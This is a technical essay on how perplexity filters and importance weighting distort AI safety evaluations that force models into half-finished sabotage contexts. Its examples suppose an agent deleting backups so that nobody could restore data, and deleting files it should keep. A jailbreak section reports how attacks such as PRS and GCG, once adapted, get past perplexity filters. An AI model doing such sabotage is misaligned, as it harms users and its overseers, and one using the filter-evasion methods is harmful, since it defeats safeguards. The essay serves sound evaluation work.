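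Statisticians have faced a similar choice when estimating the effects of medical treatments and job training without a randomized trial. They compare treated people with similar untreated people, but people whose characteristics made treatment almost certain or almost impossible have few counterparts in the other group. Statisticians call this problem limited overlap. They often respond by trimming, which means dropping people whose estimated probability of treatment (the propensity score) is close to 0 or 1.

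*Moving the Goalposts* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2006) gives a systematic method for choosing whom to drop. In many cases, keeping only people with a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9 is a good approximation. The paper's subtitle describes this as "changing the estimand", meaning the quantity that the study estimates. The trimmed result is the average effect for the people who remain, not for the whole population.

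In a well-known dataset on labour-market programmes, the method dropped 2,363 of 2,675 people. Most of the untreated people were so different from the participants that Crump and colleagues considered it essentially impossible to estimate the effect for the whole population. They argue that a precise estimate for part of the population can still be useful, and that researchers can report it alongside the imprecise estimate for everyone.

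*Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores* (2017) gives a medical example. In a study of a chemotherapy for breast cancer, no patient with stage I cancer had received the treatment, so clinicians limited the study to stages II to IV. The result therefore applies only to patients with stage II to IV cancer. Similarly, an evaluation that discards half-finished sabotage contexts measures the model's behavior only in the remaining situations.

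*Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) notes that trimming generally changes the quantity being estimated unless the researcher can assume more structure, such as the same treatment effect for everyone. Similarly, the bias formula for forced contexts gives zero when the kept and removed contexts have the same failure rate. According to the paper, small differences across many characteristics can also add up until researchers have to drop a large share of people. Long transcripts may have a similar problem because they give a model many small chances to write something else.

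Crump and colleagues defend trimming partly on the grounds that they choose whom to drop without looking at outcomes. An evaluator can do the same by scoring the likelihood of contexts before running the test. Crump and colleagues also suggest that trimming suits studies that ask whether a treatment harms at least some group. A filtered evaluation can similarly show that a model fails in at least some contexts, because failures in the kept contexts are real whatever the filter removed. But if the model doesn't fail in the kept contexts, it may still fail in the removed ones.

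Other parts of the defence don't apply to safety evaluations. Crump and colleagues define the remaining group by observed characteristics, so anyone can check whether a particular person belongs to it. "Contexts with a perplexity below 3.5 under this model" is a much less useful description, because it doesn't match any recognizable kind of situation and the contexts it covers change with every model. Researchers also trim because their data contain too few comparable people, and they often can't fill that gap afterwards, whereas an evaluator already has the removed contexts and can run them.

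Some economists object to trimming even where it is common practice. Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap*, criticize methods that replace the original question with an easier one. They simulated a standard method that should tolerate an error in either of its two component models. When the model of the outcome was wrong, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time without trimming, but only 34% of the time with trimming at a threshold of 0.10.

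They solve this by trimming and then estimating the contribution of the dropped observations from the pattern near the boundary. This brought the figure back to about 95% in the same simulation. The correction depends on a mathematical property of these estimators near the boundary, and nobody has shown that failure rates on forced contexts have a comparable property. The failure rate might therefore follow a smooth trend up to the filter's threshold and change abruptly just beyond it.

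An evaluator who can't run the removed contexts could calculate how different their results would have to be to change the conclusion. Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025) do this for trimmed studies in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*. They use ordinary statistics where there is enough overlap and calculate a worst case for the rest, assuming a limit on how quickly outcomes can change between similar people. They then raise this limit until the conclusion no longer holds, and use the data with good overlap to judge whether such rapid changes are plausible.

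In the 1,000-context example, suppose that contexts just below the threshold fail 2% of the time and that the removed ones lie on average 0.3 nats per token above it. If the failure rate rises by at most 20 percentage points per nat, the removed contexts fail at most 8% of the time, and the full-set rate is at most 1.7%. The failure rate would have to rise by about 93 points per nat for the full-set rate to reach its actual value of 3.9%. An evaluator who saw no such increase among the kept contexts might rule out a rise that steep.

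That would be a mistake in this example because the method assumes that contexts with similar scores have similar failure rates, and a harmless summary and a decision to delete backups can have nearly the same score. It would be better to measure similarity by comparing the situations themselves, but the evaluator would then need some kept contexts that show sabotage to estimate what happens in the removed ones.

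## Text written to pass the filter

In the examples so far, nobody chose the wording of a context with the filter in mind. An attacker with access to the scoring model, or to a similar one, can compute the score and search for text that passes the filter and makes the model being evaluated fail.

Let $f(y)$ be the probability that the model fails after text $y$. With a perplexity limit of $\delta$, the best an attacker can achieve is:

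$$\max_{y\,:\,\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid h)\, \le\, \delta} f(y)$$

The filter lowers this maximum substantially only if every highly effective text scores above the limit. This condition is hard to meet because an enormous number of texts score below any limit that ordinary writing can pass. An evaluator who filters a fixed set of texts instead measures how often the texts that pass the filter work. This rate can be close to zero even if the maximum is close to 1.

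### The same attacks before and after adaptation

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov et al., 2025) measures this difference for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it should refuse. The paper's filter uses a bigram model, which estimates the probability of each token from the single token before it, based on counts of token pairs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The filter rejects a prompt if any window of eight tokens has a perplexity above 38,276, a limit that passes 99.9% of ordinary text. The limit is far higher than those in earlier examples because a model that sees only one previous token predicts poorly.

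The researchers ran five published attacks on ten open-weight models, using 300 harmful requests. They then changed each attack to take the filter into account and ran it again. These are the average success rates:

| Attack | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
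| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(For GCG's original attack with the filter, the paper gives an average of 9%, but its figures for the ten models average 0.9%.)

Anyone who tested only the original version of PRS, an attack based on random search, would have concluded that the filter stops the strongest attack completely. Against the adapted version, the filter reduced the success rate by seven percentage points. Success fell from 82% to 63% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 97% to 96% on Llama 3.1 8B. The last three attacks in the table are designed to take readability into account, so the filter had little effect on them, but adapted PRS succeeded more than four times as often as the best of them.

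The adapted PRS strings were still far from natural. On Llama 2 7B, their median bigram perplexity fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the limit. A cluster of scores just below a threshold may therefore suggest that somebody optimised the text to stay under it.

Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *NeuronFuzz* that a perplexity filter lowered their automated tool's jailbreak discovery rate by only 2 to 8 percentage points on five models.

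### Stricter limits and scoring by the tested model

A stricter limit stopped more of the adapted attacks. In a smaller test with 50 requests, Boreiko and colleagues lowered the limit so that 95% of ordinary text passed instead of 99.9%, and PRS reached only about 25% success on Llama 2 7B.

This also causes the filter to discard ordinary text, especially long texts, because every extra window is another chance to fail. If each window independently has a 5% chance of failing, about 46% of 100-token texts will fail, since each contains 12 separate windows.

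Even the lenient limit rejected a lot of harmlessly worded text. The researchers translated the 300 requests into other languages without trying to make them more effective. The filter rejected 29% of the requests in German and 69% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English and none in Chinese or Korean. Yet it let through most of the attacks that somebody had adapted to pass it.

An evaluator would normally score a forced context with the tested model, not with a bigram model. Boreiko and colleagues tried this too, using Llama 2 7B to score attacks on itself, with the same 50 requests:

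| Filter | Success of adapted PRS | Median computation, relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1.0 |
| Bigram perplexity | 62% | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 7B's own perplexity | 62% | 6.8 |

Scoring with the tested model greatly increased the computation the attack needed but did not make it less successful, even though the researchers cut the search short to save computation. The filter in the last row scores windows of text, and the prompts that passed it also passed a version that scores the whole prompt at once.

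Boreiko and colleagues argue that such a filter gives a false sense of security, because successful attacks still exist but take more effort to find. In 2023, Jain and colleagues tried to adapt attacks to a perplexity filter, but their success rates were low even against a model without safety training. A filter that withstands one attempt may therefore still fail against a better one.

### An opponent who knows the filter

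When nobody has adapted the test texts to pass the filter, a low failure rate on those that pass is weak evidence of how the model would handle text from an opponent who knows the filter. The rate covers only the texts that remain after the filter removes the clumsy and accidental ones. In Nahin and colleagues' pool of attacks, for example, nearly everything the 20% rule removed came from GCG.

Well-written attacks pass even if their writers never considered a filter. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, on six open-weight models. The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, although the jailbreak succeeded in 346 of them. The records cover only 600 conversations, each tested at five thresholds, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 separate conversations would be. The prompts also included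 no gibberish to confirm that the detector worked.

Defenders of filters can reply that a defence doesn't have to be perfect. The filter in Boreiko and colleagues' main test at least slightly reduced the success of all but the weakest attacks, and it made the strongest one need more resources. An attacker who lacks them might give up. The researchers suggest that companies could make their models considerably safer by checking perplexity, with little inconvenience to users.

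This is a good reason to run a filter in a deployed service, but it doesn't justify discarding contexts from an evaluation. If the service has no filter, an attacker can send the clumsy text the evaluator discarded with no extra effort. If it has one, the evaluator should leave it on during the test and include text written to pass it.

### From prompts to forced text

All of these experiments put the attack in the user's prompt. Boreiko and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who can prefill the model's answer. Applying the results of these experiments to forced contexts is therefore an inference, and the effect could be smaller or larger there.

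It could be smaller because a filter on forced text can use a much lower limit than a filter on prompts, so a search would find fewer wordings that pass. The situation itself may also be so improbable for a well-trained model that no wording brings the score below the limit.

It could be larger because forced text doesn't need strange strings to have an effect. PRS and GCG rely on odd sequences of tokens, whereas a forced context can state in plain words that the agent has already begun the sabotage. Li and Liu's strings that resembled the opening of a helpful answer succeeded almost as often with a perplexity filter in place, although they too were part of the prompt. And because perplexity is an average, text can pass the filter even if its few decisive tokens are unlikely, as long as the rest are routine. Settling the question would require adapting forced contexts to a filter and comparing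 the failure rates before and after.

### Rewriting that softens the content

Evaluators can also optimise against the score without meaning to. Claude Opus 4.5 was much less likely to detect forced text when it imitated the tested model's style, so an evaluator might have a language model rewrite each rejected context until it passes. But if the misconduct makes the context improbable, the easiest way to improve the score may be to make the misconduct milder.

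No evaluator would accept "I sorted everything" as a rewrite of "I deleted everything", even though it scores better. An evaluator could more easily overlook a change from "I deleted the backups so that nobody could restore the data" to "I cleared out some old backups", which removes the intention and most of the harm.

Language models may soften text even without a filter. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase sentences containing slurs and other sensitive expressions, without asking it to tone them down. Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics rated a sample of the originals and paraphrases as formal, informal, derogatory or taboo, without knowing which were which. Paraphrasing lowered derogatory sentences by an average of 0.87 levels and taboo sentences by 1.7.

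Some of the drop could come from inconsistent ratings, because a sentence at the top of the scale can only move down. But formal sentences, which can only move up, rose by just 0.16 levels, so inconsistency probably doesn't explain most of the drop. The model is small and dates from 2024, and offensive language in single sentences is quite different from an agent's misconduct, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

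Rewriting a text to improve its score can change facts as well as tone. In *CHASE* (2026), a GPT model rewrote ordinary documents to raise their ranking, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited 3,472 of the accepted rewrites. It found that 93% passed every check, 3.4% contained invented facts, 2.3% were missing citations and 2.1% were missing quotations. The audit didn't check whether the rewrites had softened the originals.

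A likelihood filter can turn an occasional fault in rewriting into a common one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of rewrites soften a severe act. The faithful rewrites average 1.4 nats per token and the softened ones 1.2, both with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.1. At a limit of 1.25 nats, a perplexity of about 3.5, only 6.7% of the faithful rewrites pass, compared with 69% of the softened ones. If the evaluator rewrites every context until a version passes, the share of softened contexts in the final set is:

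$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.69}{0.20 \times 0.69 + 0.80 \times 0.067} \approx 72\%$$

If the model fails in 30% of the faithful contexts and 5% of the softened ones, the measured failure rate is 12%. Without the filter, the same rewriting would have given 25%. The evaluator could truthfully report that every scenario is still in the test, because the filter selected among versions of each context, not among the contexts themselves.

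### Checking that severity survives

Before rewriting a context, the evaluator can list the facts that must stay the same: what the agent did, what harm it caused, whether it knew, whether it had permission, and whether anyone can undo the damage. A reviewer can then check each rewrite against the list.

In *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem with user prompts. They had language models turn posts about distress and self-harm into other formats, such as an opening message to a support chatbot. The rewrites could play down a crisis or exaggerate vague distress, so the researchers made severity a pass/fail test and excluded any rewriting model that failed it more than 5% of the time, regardless of its other scores. Kimi-K2.5 was excluded because it failed 10.4% of the time, although its rewrites were of higher overall quality than those of any of the three selected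 models. A similar rule for forced contexts would prevent a good likelihood score from making up for a softened act.

An automated judge may not be enough to enforce the rule. Claude Opus 4.6 found severity failures in 2% to 4% of the selected models' rewrites. Two of the researchers compared 270 rewrites with the original posts, without knowing which model had written them, and estimated a failure rate of 10.1%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because they come from different samples and a rewrite reviewed by both people failed if either objected. The reviewers also agreed only modestly about severity, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Evaluators should therefore have at least two people review each rewrite and discuss any disagreements.

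The reviewers shouldn't see the likelihood scores, because seeing them might make the reviewers more lenient towards a version that passes. It also helps if other people rate the severity of each version separately, without knowing which is the original, as in Ferrara and colleagues' study. If a model does some of the checking, it should come from a different family than the model that did the rewriting. Tan and colleagues warn that their quality scores may be biased because a Claude model judged rewrites by another Claude model.

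Some contexts may be lost before the filter scores them because the rewriting model refuses to work on them. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to remove toxic language from texts while keeping their meaning, and dropped the texts that the model wouldn't rephrase. An evaluator who did the same with forced contexts could lose the most severe ones, so a person should rewrite any refused contexts by hand or keep the originals.

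If several faithful rewrites of a context all score as improbable, the cause is probably the situation and not the wording. Further rewriting would then improve the score mainly by changing what happens in the context.

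## Weighting unlikely contexts instead of discarding them

A likelihood filter weights contexts crudely, giving full weight to those it keeps and none to those it discards. Statisticians who study rare events instead weight each case in proportion to how often it occurs. An unlikely context then stays in the test but has only a small effect on the estimated natural failure rate.

To write the filter in this form, let $y_i$ be 1 if the model fails in the $i$-th test context and 0 otherwise. Let $g_i$ be 1 if the filter keeps the context and 0 if it doesn't. The filtered failure rate is:

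$$F_K = \frac{\sum_i g_i\, y_i}{\sum_i g_i}$$

Discarding contexts that are too unlikely treats those just past the threshold as impossible, and counts those just within it as much as contexts the model writes often.

### Importance weights

Let $T(c)$ be the share of test runs that start from context $c$, and $P(c)$, as before, how often that context arises in use. Its importance weight is the ratio of the two:

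$$w(c) = \frac{P(c)}{T(c)}$$

A context that makes up 10% of the test but 1% of normal use has a weight of 0.1. With $n$ test runs, the weighted estimate of the natural failure rate is:

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(c_i)\, y_i$$

The average of this estimate over many repetitions is exactly the natural failure rate, because the test shares cancel:

$$\sum_c T(c)\,\frac{P(c)}{T(c)}\, f(c) = \sum_c P(c)\, f(c) = F_{\text{natural}}$$

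The cancellation requires $T(c)$ to be above zero for every context in which the model can fail in use. A filter breaks this condition because it sets $T(c)$ to zero for every context it removes, and no weighting of the kept contexts can recover failures that nobody observed. Testing a random sample of the removed contexts is enough to meet the condition again. In an earlier example, the evaluator ran 20 of the 100 removed contexts and counted each one five times. Those weights made the results represent the original test set, but not normal use.

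### An example with two branches

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent enters branch B once in 1,000 runs. In B it has started deleting files that it should keep, and it fails 40% of the time. In all other runs it fails 0.1% of the time. Its natural failure rate is:

$$0.001 \times 40\% + 0.999 \times 0.1\% \approx 0.14\%$$

B causes 29% of all failures. An evaluator forces 500 runs into B and starts another 500 elsewhere, so a run in B has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 and any other run has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998. The expected results depend on how the evaluator counts the runs:

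| Method | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| Count every run equally | 20% |
| Filter out B | 0.1% |
| Weight the runs | 0.14% |

In ten million runs, the agent would fail about 14,000 times. The filtered rate predicts only about 10,000 failures, and the unweighted rate predicts two million.

The weighted estimate is right on average, but a single test of this size can be far off. The 500 runs outside B produce an average of 0.5 failures. There is a 61% chance of seeing none, which gives an estimate of about 0.04%, and a 30% chance of seeing one, which gives about 0.24%.

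The variance formula shows where this uncertainty comes from. If branch $s$ has natural share $P_s$, failure rate $f_s$ and $n_s$ test runs, then:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat F) = \sum_s P_s^2\, \frac{f_s(1-f_s)}{n_s}$$

With the even split, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, as large as the rate itself, and nearly all of the variance comes from the runs outside B. A thousand ordinary runs would have a slightly smaller standard error of 0.12 points, so the even split is a poor design for estimating this natural failure rate. The best split puts about 15 of the 1,000 runs in B and has a standard error of 0.10 points.

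The even split measures the conditional failure rate in B much more precisely, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, because a thousand ordinary runs would enter B only about once. The even split would also estimate the natural rate well if the agent never failed outside B. The natural rate would then be 0.04%, with a standard error of 0.002 points under the even split and 0.063 points with ordinary runs. Weighting therefore saves the most runs when nearly all failures happen in the situations the evaluator has chosen to test more often.

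### Unequal weights and capped weights

When weights vary a lot, a few runs can dominate the estimate. A common summary is the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the two-branch test it is about 501, because the 500 runs in B have almost no weight.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effective sample size only over the samples that show the rare event. A high value doesn't prove that the test covered everything important. If the two-branch test has 200 failures in B and none elsewhere, the effective sample size is 200, but the estimate of 0.04% misses most of the failure rate. One failure outside B would reduce the effective sample size to 1.4.

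Weights based on the likelihood of long texts vary enormously. If three forced passages have total surprisals of 80, 90 and 100 nats, and each is used in a third of the test, the first gets about 22,000 times the weight of the second and nearly 500 million times the weight of the third. The effective sample size is then almost exactly 1. Weighting by exact likelihood is therefore a stricter filter here than the one it replaces, because nearly all the weight goes to the likeliest passage.

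Evaluators sometimes cap large weights to stop a few runs from dominating. With a cap of $M$, the expected estimate becomes:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat F_M] = \sum_c \min\bigl(P(c),\, M\,T(c)\bigr)\, f(c)$$

This can only be equal to or lower than the natural failure rate. The bias is:

$$-\sum_c \max\bigl(0,\, P(c) - M\,T(c)\bigr)\, f(c)$$

Suppose a filter lets through a tenth of the B contexts, so that B appears in one in 10,000 test runs instead of one in 1,000. The correct weight for B is then 10. If the evaluator caps weights at 2, the expected estimate is 0.11%, which is closer to the 0.10% of the fully filtered test than to the true 0.14%. If the evaluator also divides by the sum of the capped weights instead of by $n$, the estimate can be too high or too low.

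There is a way to limit the weights without adding bias. If the evaluator takes a share $\alpha$ of the test from the model's ordinary runs and the rest from a chosen set of contexts with shares $T'(c)$, then:

$$w(c) = \frac{P(c)}{\alpha P(c) + (1-\alpha)\,T'(c)} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

If 10% of the runs are ordinary, no weight can exceed 10. The ordinary runs also give every context that arises in use some chance of appearing in the test.

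### Forced text with a known source

An evaluator can calculate the weight of a forced text if another model wrote it and both models' probabilities are available. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this to measure how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They make an unsafe version of the model by activation steering, which adds a vector to its internal activations as it writes. They sample answers from it and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

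In one variant, the unsafe version writes only the first $t$ tokens and the original model writes the rest. This is a forced context, except that the evaluator knows exactly how likely the source was to produce it. Both probabilities include the original model's continuation, so it cancels and the weight depends only on the opening:

$$w = \frac{p(x_1, \ldots, x_t)}{q(x_1, \ldots, x_t)}$$

Suppose an opening has a probability of 0.001 under the original model $p$ and 0.2 under the unsafe version $q$. A harmful answer that follows it then counts as 0.001/0.2 = 0.005 of an answer. A likelihood filter might instead discard the opening.

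Angell and colleagues tested the method on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, without adding any jailbreak. For most requests, 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. The ordinary samples also show that a small test can miss many harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled randomly 10,000 times per request.

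Including unlikely text can also change which model looks safer. Qwen2.5 7B, like Llama, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but after 10,000 samples its figure was 64%, ten points below Llama's.

### Weighted Ensemble sampling

In Weighted Ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues adapted from physical simulations, the model under test writes every token, so the method needs neither an unsafe model nor forced text from outside. The software saves computation by copying partial answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event and dropping some of the common ones.

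The two-branch example can illustrate the steps:

1. The software starts 1,000 empty answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000.
2. The model extends each answer by a few tokens, and the weights stay the same.
3. The software groups partial answers that seem to have similar chances of ending in failure. Suppose 999 look ordinary and one has entered B.
4. Each group gets 500 places. The software fills them by drawing answers from the group at random, in proportion to their weights, and shares the group's total weight equally among the copies. The single answer in B becomes 500 copies with a weight of 0.000002 each. The ordinary group shrinks to 500 answers with a weight of 0.001998 each.
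5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 until the answers are nearly complete. The model then finishes them, and the software adds up the weights of those that failed.

If 40% of the copies in B fail, they contribute 200 × 0.000002 = 0.04%. The ordinary answers contribute about 0.1% on average, so the total is again 0.14%. The procedure produces the same even split as before, without anyone needing to know how often the agent enters B or write any text to put it there.

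In roughly one run out of three, none of the 1,000 answers will enter B in the first place, and the estimate will leave B out. In other runs, two or three will enter, and B will count double or triple. The 500 copies also share one beginning, so they provide little information about other ways of entering B.

The estimate is unbiased because neither extending nor copying changes its expected value. Let $\psi(x)$ be the probability that a partial answer $x$ ends in failure, and consider the weighted sum over all current answers:

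$$S = \sum_i w_i\, \psi(x_i)$$

At the start, every answer is empty and $S$ is the failure rate the evaluator wants to know. When the model extends an answer, its chance of failure may rise or fall, but the average over all possible extensions equals the chance before. When the software refills a group with total weight $W$ by drawing $n$ copies, the group's expected contribution is:

$$n \cdot \frac{W}{n} \sum_i \frac{w_i}{W}\, \psi(x_i) = \sum_i w_i\, \psi(x_i)$$

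This equals the group's previous contribution. At the end, $\psi$ is 1 for failed answers and 0 for the others, so $S$ is the sum of the failed answers' weights.

The proof holds for any grouping, including a random one, but the grouping strongly affects the variance. A refilled group adds $W^2 V / n$ to the variance, where $V$ is the weighted variance of $\psi$ among its members. If the software groups the few answers that are likely to fail with harmless ones, it may drop the likely failures.

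### Results on rare toxic stories and harmful answers

Liu and colleagues first looked for toxic continuations from TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. The continuations were 20 tokens long, and the software regrouped them every four tokens. For one story opening, about a girl who finds a huge cabinet, 1,048,576 ordinary samples gave a toxicity rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each method below then had 14,336 samples per run. Twisted SMC and the method of Angell and colleagues used most of theirs to adapt a sampler that favours toxic text. The estimates and their standard deviations between runs are in units of 10⁻⁵:

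| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Runs that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted SMC | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% |
| Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by toxicity score | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, internal activations first, then toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% |

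The last version did best, probably because the first few words of a story rarely sound toxic, even if the story soon will. The model's internal activations can contain signs of toxicity before the text does. By the paper's calculation, ordinary sampling would need 2.16 times as many samples for the same precision. With 14,336 ordinary samples, an evaluator would find no toxic story at all about 84% of the time.

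The average estimates are too uncertain to rank the methods. The reference rate corresponds to only 13 toxic stories, which gives it a standard error of about 28%. Even for the best version, the standard deviation between runs is larger than the estimate. The paper also lists an effective sample size of 4,085 for random groups, which can't be right because, under the paper's definition, it can't exceed the number of samples that show the event, and only about 14 did.

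The second experiment used harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with 256-token answers and 1,024 samples per run. For three requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the average estimates from Weighted Ensemble were off by 14%, 16% and 26%, while those from Angell and colleagues' method were off by 31%, 44% and 129%.

However, the first two kinds of harmful answer weren't very rare, at 2.6% and 3.8% of ordinary samples. At those rates, 1,024 ordinary samples would have given estimates with standard deviations of about 0.5 and 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.5 and 0.8 for Weighted Ensemble. The method clearly reduced the standard deviation only for the third request, which had a rate of 0.25%, from about 0.16 points to 0.07. Each of these results comes from only five runs.

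In another test, Liu and colleagues sampled stories, then lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and reused the same samples. For one opening, the reference rate under the broadest definition was 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. The version of Weighted Ensemble that did best in the table above gave 2.85 × 10⁻⁴, but Twisted SMC gave 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ and the method of Angell and colleagues gave 1.21 × 10⁻⁴. These last two methods had been tuned to find the most toxic stories and seldom produced the milder ones that now counted. A likelihood filter has the same weakness in a more extreme form, because an evaluator who later decides that a discarded situation matters has no results for it.

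### Rare inputs and extreme contexts

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced this kind of estimation for language models, but varied the input instead of the answer. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or unrelated English words, and the models had one, two or four layers. They measured token probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and distribution, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was allowed 65,536 model calls.

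Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. They searched for inputs that favoured the token and weighted each one by its natural probability divided by its probability under the search. Two others extrapolated from the model's internal activations or output scores, without finding an input that produced the token. Importance sampling was the most accurate. These experiments differ greatly from cases of agent misconduct, since every input token was independent of the others and the output was a single token.

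A search that finds nothing returns an estimate of zero, and Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that importance sampling often does this for the rarest tokens. Zeros are also a problem for the measure of error that Wu and Hilton used. For a true rate $F$ and an estimate $\hat F$, it is:

$$D = \frac{F}{\hat F} - \ln\frac{F}{\hat F} - 1$$

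An estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.4, one ten times too low has an error of 6.7, and an estimate of zero has an infinite error. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't know in practice.

Parulekar and Liu propose an error measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. This choice affected which method performed best. Their own method, which searches the space of internal activations, often did best when both errors were penalized about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do best when underestimates were penalized much more. Filtering tends to underestimate when the removed contexts lead to failure more often than the kept ones, so it is a worse choice for an evaluator who considers a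 missed danger more serious than a false alarm.

To forecast the highest failure probability among many queries, Jones and colleagues convert the failure probability $p$ of each query in a small test to a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

For the highest scores, $\psi$ should be roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of queries. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to larger numbers of queries. In tests that used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that used all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

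Because only ten queries determine the line, a filter could change the whole forecast by removing a handful of contexts, even if thousands remained. The method also assumes that the test queries are a random sample of the queries in actual use. Forced contexts that an evaluator chose because they were interesting don't meet this assumption, with or without a filter.

| Source | What varies | What the method estimates |
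|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | The input | How often a random input makes one particular token the top choice |
| Angell and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | The answer | How often one fixed input leads to a rare kind of answer |
| Jones and colleagues | The input and the answer | The highest failure probability among many queries, and the chance of at least one failure |

None of these is the rate at which a model fails once it is in a situation such as half-finished sabotage, although the methods that vary the answer could help an evaluator find natural examples of such a situation.

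### When a forced context has no usable weight

Importance weights for forced text require the tested model's token probabilities, which developers of closed models may not provide. Weighted Ensemble doesn't need these probabilities, because its weights come from dividing up groups. It can group answers by a harmfulness score instead of internal activations, with some loss of precision. But the software must be able to stop the model partway through an answer and continue from copies of the partial answer. With an agent, it would also have to copy the state of the files and programs the agent was using.

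Even with full access, the likelihood of one wording can be far below the probability of the situation it describes. Jones and colleagues had this problem when they measured the probability of one exact sentence with instructions for making chlorine gas, because the same instructions in a different order didn't count. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and counted any that contained a key term, which was more realistic but took much more compute.

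If an agent has 1,000 equally likely ways to report a deletion, as in the earlier example, an evaluator who weights one wording by its own likelihood would underestimate the situation's contribution by a factor of 1,000.

Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The evaluator therefore has to use several wordings of each situation and estimate the situation's frequency from sampled continuations.

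Hand-written contexts have a further problem. The weight formula needs $T(c)$, the probability that the source would supply the text, and nobody can calculate how likely a researcher was to write a particular sentence. The evaluator can still treat the texts as a fixed list. For a given history $h$, and provided that none of the texts is the beginning of another, the probability that the model writes one of them and then fails is:

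$$\sum_{y \in \text{list}} L(y \mid h)\, f(y)$$

This is a valid lower limit on the failure probability after that history, since the model could also fail in other ways. With long texts, however, it is too close to zero to be useful.

Likelihood is also the wrong basis for weighting text that comes from a user, an attacker or another model. Usage records might show how often such text arrives. Without them, the evaluator has no $P(c)$ and can't calculate a natural failure rate.

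The evaluator can still measure how often the model fails in each scenario, counting the chosen contexts equally. In the two-branch example, this gives a 40% failure rate for B, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 44%. The interval accounts for chance variation across the contexts tested, but doesn't show whether they represent every way of reaching B. The failure rate doesn't depend on how often the agent enters B, though the total number of failures does. The expected total is 400 failures per million runs if the agent enters B once in 1,000 runs, and four if it enters B once in 100,000. Anyone who gets a better estimate of that frequency can redo the multiplication without repeating the test.

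## What to report with filtered results

Evaluators who still want to filter should publish enough for readers to see how the filter affected the result. Most of this takes little extra work, because they have to score every context anyway and can run the discarded ones alongside the rest.

### The minimum report

| What to report | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Scoring model, chat template, scored tokens and length correction | Contexts dropped because of how the evaluator computed the score |
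| Threshold, how the evaluator chose it, and whether that was before seeing results | A reference set unlike the test, or a threshold picked for the failure rate it gives |
| Number of contexts removed, by scenario and severity | A filter that empties one scenario while removing few contexts overall |
| Failure rates with and without the filter | A low failure rate that comes mostly from the filter |
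| Failure rates by likelihood band | Failures concentrated among the least likely contexts |
| Results at several thresholds | A conclusion that holds at only one cut-off |

"Perplexity below 3.5" is not a usable description by itself, because the score depends on every choice in the first row.

Evaluators should label the scenarios and their severity before running the filter. Otherwise, they could merge a scenario that lost most of its contexts with a larger one that lost few, which would hide the loss in the table.

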